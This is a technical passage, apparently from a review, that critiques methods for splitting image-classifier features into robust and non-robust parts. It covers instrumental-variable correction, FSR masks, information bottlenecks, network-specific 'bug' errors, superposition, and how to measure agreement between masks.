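The same group's 2023 successor replaces the mask with instrumental-variable regression, a method from economics for finding causes without an experiment. For example, people with more schooling earn more, but ability or family background may raise both. Such hidden common causes are called confounders. An instrument is something that changes schooling and affects earnings in no other way, and the economist David Card used growing up near a college. Suppose this adds half a year of schooling on average and raises earnings by 3%. Then a year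 of schooling raises earnings by about 6%, and differences in ability don't bias this estimate.

Kim and colleagues' instrument is the change that an attack makes in the feature map, $d=Z_{adv}-Z$. The attacked feature map corresponds to schooling, and "causal features" correspond to earnings. Causal features are features from which the head would predict the right class despite the attack. They can't be observed, so training uses the correct label in their place.

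Two small convolutional networks then compete. The first, g, takes d and returns a distorted version that should make the head as wrong as possible while staying close to d on average. The second, h, takes g(d) and returns a correction that should make the head right again. If CE is the cross-entropy for the correct class when the head receives the given features, the contest is

$$\min_h\max_g\ \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(Z+h(g(d)))\cdot\mathrm{CE}(Z+g(d))\big]-\big|\mathbb E[d-g(d)]\big|^2 .$$

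(The published formula has the opposite sign on the first term, which would reward h for errors and is presumably a slip.)

Kim and colleagues report that the head is much more accurate with the corrected features, Z + h(d), than with the attacked ones. But Z is the clean feature map, so even if h always returned zero, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise from about 45% to about 78%. The right comparison is therefore with clean accuracy. The correction also needs both the clean and the attacked picture, so, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot serve as a defence by itself.

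### Do the checks of the instrument suffice?

A valid instrument has to meet three conditions, and the 2023 paper offers a check of each across nine combinations of network and dataset.

Relevance means that the instrument affects the treatment. This condition holds because the correlation between d and the attacked features is 0.7 to 0.9. A high correlation is expected, since the attacked features are the clean features plus d.

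The exclusion restriction means that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Kim and colleagues fed only d to the head and got 0.0% accuracy every time, which they take to mean that d has no direct bearing on the prediction. But an input with no information about the class would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by chance. Zero accuracy means that d reliably points away from the correct class, as expected of a change designed to lower that class's score.

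Unconfoundedness requires the instrument to be unrelated to the other causes of error. The evidence for it is that adversarially trained networks still classify some attacked pictures correctly, but this does not test independence. The attack computes d from the picture, the label and the network's weights in order to produce an error. If a fragile texture makes a picture easy to attack, that texture affects both d and the error, so it is a confounder.

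Two of the three conditions therefore lack support, and calling the method "causal" overstates what it shows. The method also no longer addresses the original question, because h can change every channel and does not attribute the errors to a non-robust group.

The correction is still useful in training. Kim and colleagues search for a small change to the picture that reproduces the head's output on the corrected features. They then add a KL penalty to adversarial training, which pulls the output on attacked pictures towards that output. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 comparisons, across three networks, three datasets and five kinds of training. The largest gain was for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, from 45.6% to 49.5%, and clean accuracy there rose from 84.3% to 85.7%.

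The gain does not require the causal interpretation to be true. The corrected features contain the clean ones, so the penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked pictures. TRADES alone reached 49.0% on the same network, and adding the new penalty to it gained only 1.1 points.

### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool only one network, showing that an adversarial error need not involve a useful feature. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a quirk of one set of trained weights and neither adds nor removes a predictive feature of the data.

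To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. Such copies usually learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes a real feature should affect them too. The measure is the distance between the copies' average output on the original picture and on the attacked one, divided by the usual distance between clean pictures of the two classes. It is about 1 if the attack changes the picture as much as a real change of class would, and near 0 if only the attacked network notices. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results under 100-step PGD were:

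| Training | $L_\infty$ limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks below 0.01 | Successful attacks below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

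The first adversarial row is closest to the networks that Kim and colleagues split, because they trained theirs with a limit of about 8/255. Between 9% and 37% of the successful attacks in that row barely affected the other copies, depending on the cutoff. On SVHN, with a smaller network, the share below 0.10 was only 9.4%. Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably form a continuum, and that the measure fails when copies of a network learn different things. For example, a real feature that only one copy had learned would count as a bug.

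The shares describe only what PGD did, and other attacks can use bugs more. At 8/255, PGD hardly used bugs against the standard network. At the same limit, Nakkiran's perturbations fooled a standard ResNet-18 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations transferred 52.1% of the time.

Data augmentation also corrects errors caused by bugs far more often than errors caused by features. Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to images attacked at 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the true class 85.7% of the time.

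Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, evidently removed bugs but left the features as fragile as before. At a limit of 1/255, SAM cut the share of successful attacks below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

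Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 that had memorised 10,000 such pictures, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from overfitting.

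A two-part split has no separate category for errors like these. A bug must still change activations in the last convolutional layer, where every channel belongs to one part or the other. By the arithmetic above, the non-robust part's prediction will usually match the resulting error, whether or not the attack used a non-robust feature. A substantial share of the errors could therefore be bugs even with 93% agreement.

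That does not rule out non-robust features as a cause of adversarial errors. Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed to explain every adversarial example, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the attacks that use features.

A separate dispute is whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that encoders trained on robust features without labels were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, and suggested that such features may be insufficient. Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a network given standard training on a "robust" version of CIFAR-10. It got only 2.0% right under attack at 8/255, but fewer than 10% of the successful attacks fell below 0.10. The network had apparently relearned non-robust features from data meant to exclude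 them.

### Interference between features

An error can also arise from the way features share space. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature i and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature j as

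$$v_j^\top\sum_i a_iv_i=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker raises each by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the reading of feature j, but together they add 0.25. The weakness lies in the overlaps rather than in any single feature, so a method that labels channels one at a time would have difficulty representing it.

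*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in small artificial networks that such overlap is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, though not necessary. The perturbations PGD found were close to those predicted from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that toy networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network such as ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training there, and only through an indirect measure.

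The best evidence for a clean division also comes from a toy network. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a network to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 hidden units. The experiment fixed in advance which features were robust, with 30 strong (robust) features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak (non-robust) ones multiplied by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. After standard training, it dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

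The features in this experiment really do fall into robust and non-robust groups, and adversarial training separates them without being given the groups. But the design makes them unusually easy to separate. The attack's limit was 10% of the average input size, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could erase or fake any weak feature while the strong ones mostly survived. Image classifiers have no such gap in feature strength, and no list of true features against which to check a split.

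## Does the split stay the same when the settings or the method change?

We can check whether a split is stable even without a list of true features. If the two parts are properties of the network, we should find roughly the same parts at different settings, with different methods, and in networks trained from different random starts. Published experiments cover different settings fairly well but hardly cover different methods or random starts.

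### The effect of β

In the information-bottleneck method, β sets the weight of the information penalty. Kim and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. As β increased, the robust part's accuracy rose and then fell, the non-robust part's accuracy rose steadily, and the number of robust channels kept decreasing. Above β = 5, the non-robust part was more accurate than the robust part in some networks.

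They explain that a suitable β picks out the robust channels, whereas one that is too large only compresses the representation. The robust channels that the method then misses are counted as non-robust, which raises the accuracy of the non-robust part. Under this explanation, each channel is either robust or not regardless of β, and a bad β only makes the method misclassify some of them.

The published loss suggests a simpler explanation, that β sets the penalty for extra noise and so affects whether a channel counts as robust. In the earlier example, a channel's noise passes through a ReLU and favours the correct class, with a natural variance of 0.04 and a tolerance T of 0.25. That channel counts as robust at β = 0.3, but once β exceeds about 0.38, its best noise variance drops below T and it counts as non-robust. Kim and colleagues used 0.3 for VGG-16, but for WideResNet they used 0.5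 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN, so a channel with the same effect on the prediction could get different labels in the two networks.

The swap at high β also follows from this penalty. Each robust channel with a natural variance of 0.04 adds at least 0.50β to the loss, which is 2.5 at β = 5. Guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3, so unless the head is confidently wrong, no such channel can lower that loss enough to offset what its noise adds. Only channels with natural variances closer to T can still count as robust. The robust part is then nearly empty and the non-robust part is nearly the whole feature map, so the accuracies would swap even if all the channels were equally fragile.

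The initial rise may have a similar cause. When β is 0, a channel with little influence on the prediction gets almost no gradient, so its noise variance can stay near the starting value of 0.48. If T is below that value, the channel counts as robust, even if it weakly supports a wrong class. A moderate β moves such channels out of the robust part.

Splitting the channels at random into parts of the same sizes at each β could help test the two accounts. If the accuracies of the random parts also swapped, the swap would reflect only the number of channels. It would also help to know whether the robust channels at a high β are a subset of those at a low β, but Kim and colleagues report only how many there are. The steady decline in that number is some evidence against two distinct groups. If there were a wide gap between the groups, we would expect the number to hardly change over some range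 of β.

### Networks with standard training

When Kim and colleagues applied the method to networks with standard training, the non-robust part was more accurate than the robust part, the opposite of what they wanted. Far fewer channels also counted as robust. Their explanation is that standard training uses any feature that predicts the class, including fragile ones, so predictiveness is not a good criterion for separating robust features from non-robust ones.

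That is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the method separates channels by robustness. The loss includes no attack for either kind of network, so the method sorts channels by the same criterion in both. If that criterion does not identify robust channels after standard training, it can identify them after adversarial training only if the predictive channels in that network also happen to be robust. The method would then be separating more useful channels from less useful ones, in a network where most useful evidence is already fairly robust.

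Confidence could also explain why so few channels pass, because the remaining cross-entropy limits how many can be robust, as shown earlier. If a standard network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% when the channels have only their natural level of noise, its cross-entropy is 0.001. At β = 0.3 and T = 0.25, the penalty for even a channel with a natural variance of 0.20 is at least 0.0035, which is more than the remaining cross-entropy, so the channel cannot pass.

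Adversarially trained networks are usually much less confident. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 gave its correct predictions on clean CIFAR-10 pictures an average probability of 84%. That corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.17, which allows up to 49 such channels. The difference in the number of robust channels could therefore arise even if the channels respond to an attack in the same way.

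An easy way to test whether confidence affects the split is to divide all of a standard network's class scores by a constant, such as 5. This lowers the network's confidence without changing its predictions or features. If many more channels then counted as robust, the original result would have been largely due to confidence. Kim and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect such a change.

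### How much the choice of activations matters

The learned mask of FSR allows a different kind of test, because one can replace the mask and see how much robustness the network loses. Kim, Cho and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again requiring the network to withstand all four of their standard attacks:

| Which activations the module corrects | Accuracy under the four attacks |
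|---|---|
| None (adversarial training alone) | 45.51% |
| Those with the lowest values | 46.42% |
| A random selection | 46.77% |
| Those picked by a binary mask | 46.91% |
| All of them | 47.60% |
| Those picked by the learned soft mask | 48.34% |

The full module gains 2.83 points over adversarial training alone. Correcting everything without separation gains 2.09 points, so the separation adds 0.74 points, about a quarter of the total gain.

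Kim, Cho and colleagues emphasise the larger gap, 1.57 points between the learned and random masks, as a sign that FSR identifies the non-robust activations. But the random mask does worse than no mask, presumably because it leaves uncorrected many activations that would have benefited from correction. Part of the gap may therefore be due to how many activations each mask selects. A random mask that selected the same share as the learned one would be a better control.

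A difference of 0.74 points is also small compared with the variation between training runs. In the 2026 module's experiments, FSR retrained with its recommended settings reached 47.67% on the same measure, 0.67 points below the original figure. The network without FSR reached 46.05%, 0.54 points above the original. FSR's gain fell from 2.83 points to 1.62. Establishing how much the separation contributes would require several runs of each version.

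**Soft and binary masks.** FSR's soft mask is already nearly binary at test time, so a binary mask differs mainly in training, where it passes no gradient back. Unless the code supplies a substitute gradient, the Separation Net learns nothing about which activations to select, and its mask would be close to arbitrary. This is consistent with the binary mask giving almost the same accuracy as the random mask. Kim, Cho and colleagues also found that robustness was highest at a temperature of 0.1 and fell when the mask was sharper or softer.

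Replacing the soft mask with a hard one reduces robustness less in the amplification-and-attenuation module. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports 46.83% accuracy under AutoAttack with a hard mask and 47.28% with a soft one, against 44.28% without the module. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, the hard mask kept about half of the soft mask's gain. A version that swapped the formulas for scaling the selected and unselected activations reached 46.88% on ResNet-18, so the network evidently adapts to very different treatments of the two groups.

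**The wrong-class target.** Kim, Cho and colleagues tried two more targets for FSR's non-robust part besides the most likely mistake and the uniform target (47.90%), both described earlier. Maximising the prediction's uncertainty gave 47.88%, and averaging the loss over all the wrong classes gave 47.42%.

The targets define quite different non-robust parts. If the target is the most likely wrong class, the non-robust part should contain evidence for that class, whereas with a uniform target it should not favor any class. Yet the four accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. Kim, Cho and colleagues write that their chosen target is best under every attack, but their figures show that all three alternatives do slightly better under CW and one does better under FGSM. These results give little reason to prefer one definition of "non-robust" over another.

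**The layer.** Both modules can go after any of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers. The accuracies below use the same set of four attacks:

| Position | FSR | Amplification and attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 45.51% | 46.05% |
| Block 1 | 44.89% | 48.58% |
| Block 2 | 45.28% | 47.71% |
| Block 3 | 46.33% | 47.85% |
| Block 4 | 48.34% | 51.04% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 46.91% | 38.47% |

Kim, Cho and colleagues say the last block works best because deeper layers hold information closer to the final class. This fits FSR well, since its accuracy rises from block to block. But FSR sorts activations by the class they support, so it should work best wherever the class is easiest to read, and the result doesn't show where in the network the fragile evidence is. For the other module, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* suggests that placing it early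 may interfere with learning low-level features, and that early blocks may have too few channels for a meaningful mask. That fits the poor result after the first block of WideResNet-34-10 (42.55% under AutoAttack, against 48.18% without the module). But the module works about equally well after the second and third blocks (51.69% and 51.62%), and in ResNet-18 it helps after any one of the blocks, with no steady trend.

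Using two modules at once works worse than using one, and for amplification and attenuation it works much worse than using none. We wouldn't expect this if each module simply dealt with the non-robust features at its own layer. The bottleneck method has no such comparison because Kim and colleagues split only the last convolutional layer and left the lower ones to future work.

### What each method calls robust

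The methods also differ in what they are designed to find. Suppose one channel responds to the fine texture of fur. On clean pictures, its activation is 1 for every deer and 0 for every bird, and each unit of activation raises the deer score by 3 relative to the bird score. The other channels together raise the bird score by 1 relative to the deer score, so the network classifies a clean deer correctly, with a lead of 2. If an attack lowers the activation to 0.2, "bird" leads by 0.4.

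| Criterion | Method | What makes a channel robust | Fur channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance to noise | Information bottleneck | Its fitted noise variance exceeds T | Non-robust |
| Support for the true class | FSR | It helps a classifier choose the correct class | Robust |
| Independence from the input | H-SPLID | It carries little about the picture beyond the class | Robust |
| Sameness under attack | Three encoders | It changes little when the picture is attacked | Non-robust |

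FSR's criterion favours the fur channel because it supports "deer" before the attack and, more weakly, afterwards. The H-SPLID criterion of Miklautz and colleagues also favours it, because the channel's activation is the same for all clean pictures of a class. But the channel loses 80% of its activation under attack, and this loss causes the error, so it fails the test of whether activation stays the same under attack.

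With a natural variance of 0.04 and a T of 0.25, the noise criterion classifies the channel as non-robust at any positive β. The published threshold counts a channel as robust only if extra noise improves the prediction, and here noise makes it worse on average. This has nothing to do with the attack, and the channel still tolerates noise fairly well in the ordinary sense, since "deer" stays ahead 91% of the time under noise with a scale of 0.5.

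The two tests can also disagree in the opposite way. If a channel responds to a large branch behind the deer and supports the label "bird", an attack may leave it unchanged. The channel is then robust by the test of sameness but non-robust by FSR's test.

Of the four criteria, staying the same under attack is closest to the 2019 definition of a robust feature, but it is not enough by itself, because a channel that is always 0 never changes under attack and carries no information. The three-encoder method therefore also requires its robust part to predict the correct class.

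*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* likewise combines two criteria. Its ranking loss uses the correct label, and a second loss encourages similar class scores for a clean image and its attacked version. Removing the ranking loss lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.87 points, and removing the second loss lowered it by 0.58. The later causal method of Kim and colleagues does not sort channels, so it has no mask to compare.

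### How to measure agreement between masks

No published study appears to compare the masks that these methods produce on the same network, or the masks that one method produces on networks trained from different random starts. This is a serious gap because very different masks can lead to similar gains in accuracy, as FSR's ablations suggest.

Such a comparison has to allow for chance. If one mask selects a channels out of C, and another selects b channels independently, they share

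$$\frac{ab}{C}$$

channels on average. With 512 channels, masks of 200 and 150 share about 59 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. An overlap of 75 would therefore be very unlikely by chance, but it would still mean that half of the smaller mask's channels were missing from the larger one.

Three common measures give quite different impressions of the same overlap. Raw agreement is the share of all channels that get the same label from both masks. Intersection over union divides the number of shared channels by the number that either mask selects. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

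$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, here 0.545.

| Shared channels | Raw agreement | Intersection over union | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (chance) | 55% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 71% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 150 (the maximum) | 90% | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Raw agreement is the most misleading measure, especially when few channels are robust. Two unrelated masks that each select 32 of the 512 channels would agree on about 88% of all channels by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it cannot reach 1 when the masks differ in size, even if one lies entirely inside the other. Comparing the underlying scores as well would help, because that comparison depends less on where each method sets its threshold. For example, one could check whether channels with a high fitted noise scale also get high scores from a mask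 trained on the same frozen network.

The comparison would also need two controls. The first is to refit the same method with fresh random noise and measure how closely the masks agree, which gives a sensible ceiling for that method's agreement with another. The second is needed when both methods use the correct label, because their masks may agree only because both favour channels that support that label. One could check this by comparing one method's mask for a picture of a deer with the other method's mask for a picture of a different deer. If these masks agreed as closely as the two methods' masks for the same picture, the agreement would reflect the class rather than the picture.

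Comparing two networks is harder, because channel 17 in one has no particular relation to channel 17 in the other. It requires first pairing channels whose activations rise and fall together over many pictures. Some channels may have no good match, and leaving them out would make the split look more stable than it is.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests whether its pixel masks depend on what a network has learned by running the same procedure on a pretrained network and on one with random weights. Over 100 ImageNet pictures, the two sets of masks had a correlation of 0.278 and an intersection over union of only 0.042, so the masks did depend on the learned weights. This comparison is simpler for pixels than for channels because pixels keep their positions when the weights change. But one could still test the bottleneck method by running it on a random network. If the robust part of that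 network's representation also predicted the supplied label almost perfectly, such accuracy would be little evidence of learned robust features.

### Is there a clean cut to find?

Perhaps the methods give different splits because networks contain no sharp boundary between robust and non-robust features. By definition, the boundary depends on the perturbation limit ε, since a feature that survives a small change may fail under a larger one. Any single dividing line would then be a convention, like the one between tall and short people. It would be less arbitrary if most features were either very fragile or very robust.

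Springer and colleagues give a reason to expect many features to fall between robust and non-robust. In their account, robust features respond to a whole recognisable pattern, such as a dog's face. Some non-robust features, which they call entangled, respond to small pieces of the same pattern, such as the texture of the nose. Other non-robust features respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. Their experiments with relabelled pictures, described earlier, indicate that networks learn entangled features but do not show how common these features are.

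Entanglement also suggests that the non-robust part may vary between networks. A dog's face has many small pieces that predict "dog", and two networks can learn different ones. To test this, Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test pictures so that only one network's features were useful, then had a second network with standard training classify them. The second network classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from a standard network, 79.9% when they came from a network adversarially trained at an $L_2$ limit of 1/16, and 56.3% when the limit was 1.

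They conclude that robust features are more widely shared. However, each rebuilt picture starts from an unrelated one, and pictures built from less robust networks stay closer to their starting point. Content left over from the starting picture may cause some of the second network's low accuracy with standard features.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using attacks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, perturbed 1,000 ImageNet pictures until a ResNet-50 returned a chosen wrong class, then tested whether other networks returned the same class. This should happen more often when the networks use similar features in similar ways. The attack had an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, and the columns show the $L_2$ limit used to train the ResNet-50:

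| Network tested | Standard training | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust network shares more features with each of these networks than a standard one does. For the two convolutional networks, VGG16 and Xception, the success rate falls again as the source becomes more robust. The researchers suggest that a more robust source doesn't use many of the non-robust features that the other networks use. If so, some of the most widely shared features are moderately robust, and a two-way split would have to label each of them either robust or non-robust.

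These results suggest that robust features are more widely shared between networks. If so, once the channels of two networks are matched, the parts a mask marks as robust should agree better than the parts it marks as non-robust. If they don't, the masking method is probably sorting channels by something other than robustness.

In Elimadi's toy network, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features planted as weak, which is evidence that clean groups exist. But the same paper also tested a network with no planted groups, where all 100 features had the same strength and distribution. Adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training at all four sparsity levels.

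In that experiment, no feature was more robust than any other before training. The dropped features tended to be those that overlapped more harmfully with the rest, and this overlap depends on how training happened to arrange them. Training from a different random start would presumably drop a different set. So a network can drop some features under attack even when nothing in the data makes them less robust than the others, and a split that is accurate for one network may not be accurate for another.

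A mask over units could fail to separate strong features from weak ones even when the features were planted as two distinct groups. At the two highest sparsity levels, the standard network represented all 100 features with 20 hidden units, so features had to share units. Removing a unit could then weaken strong and weak features together. Splitting the space into two subspaces might not help either, because the directions of 30 strong features can fill all 20 dimensions and leave none for the weak ones.

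Elimadi tested which features training discards, not whether a separation method can recover the groups, but the result raises a problem for methods that start from an adversarially trained network. In the toy network, adversarial training had already removed every non-robust feature, so a method that returned a non-robust part from it would be wrong. Real adversarially trained classifiers still make many errors under attack, but those errors need not come from features that are non-robust under the 2019 definition.
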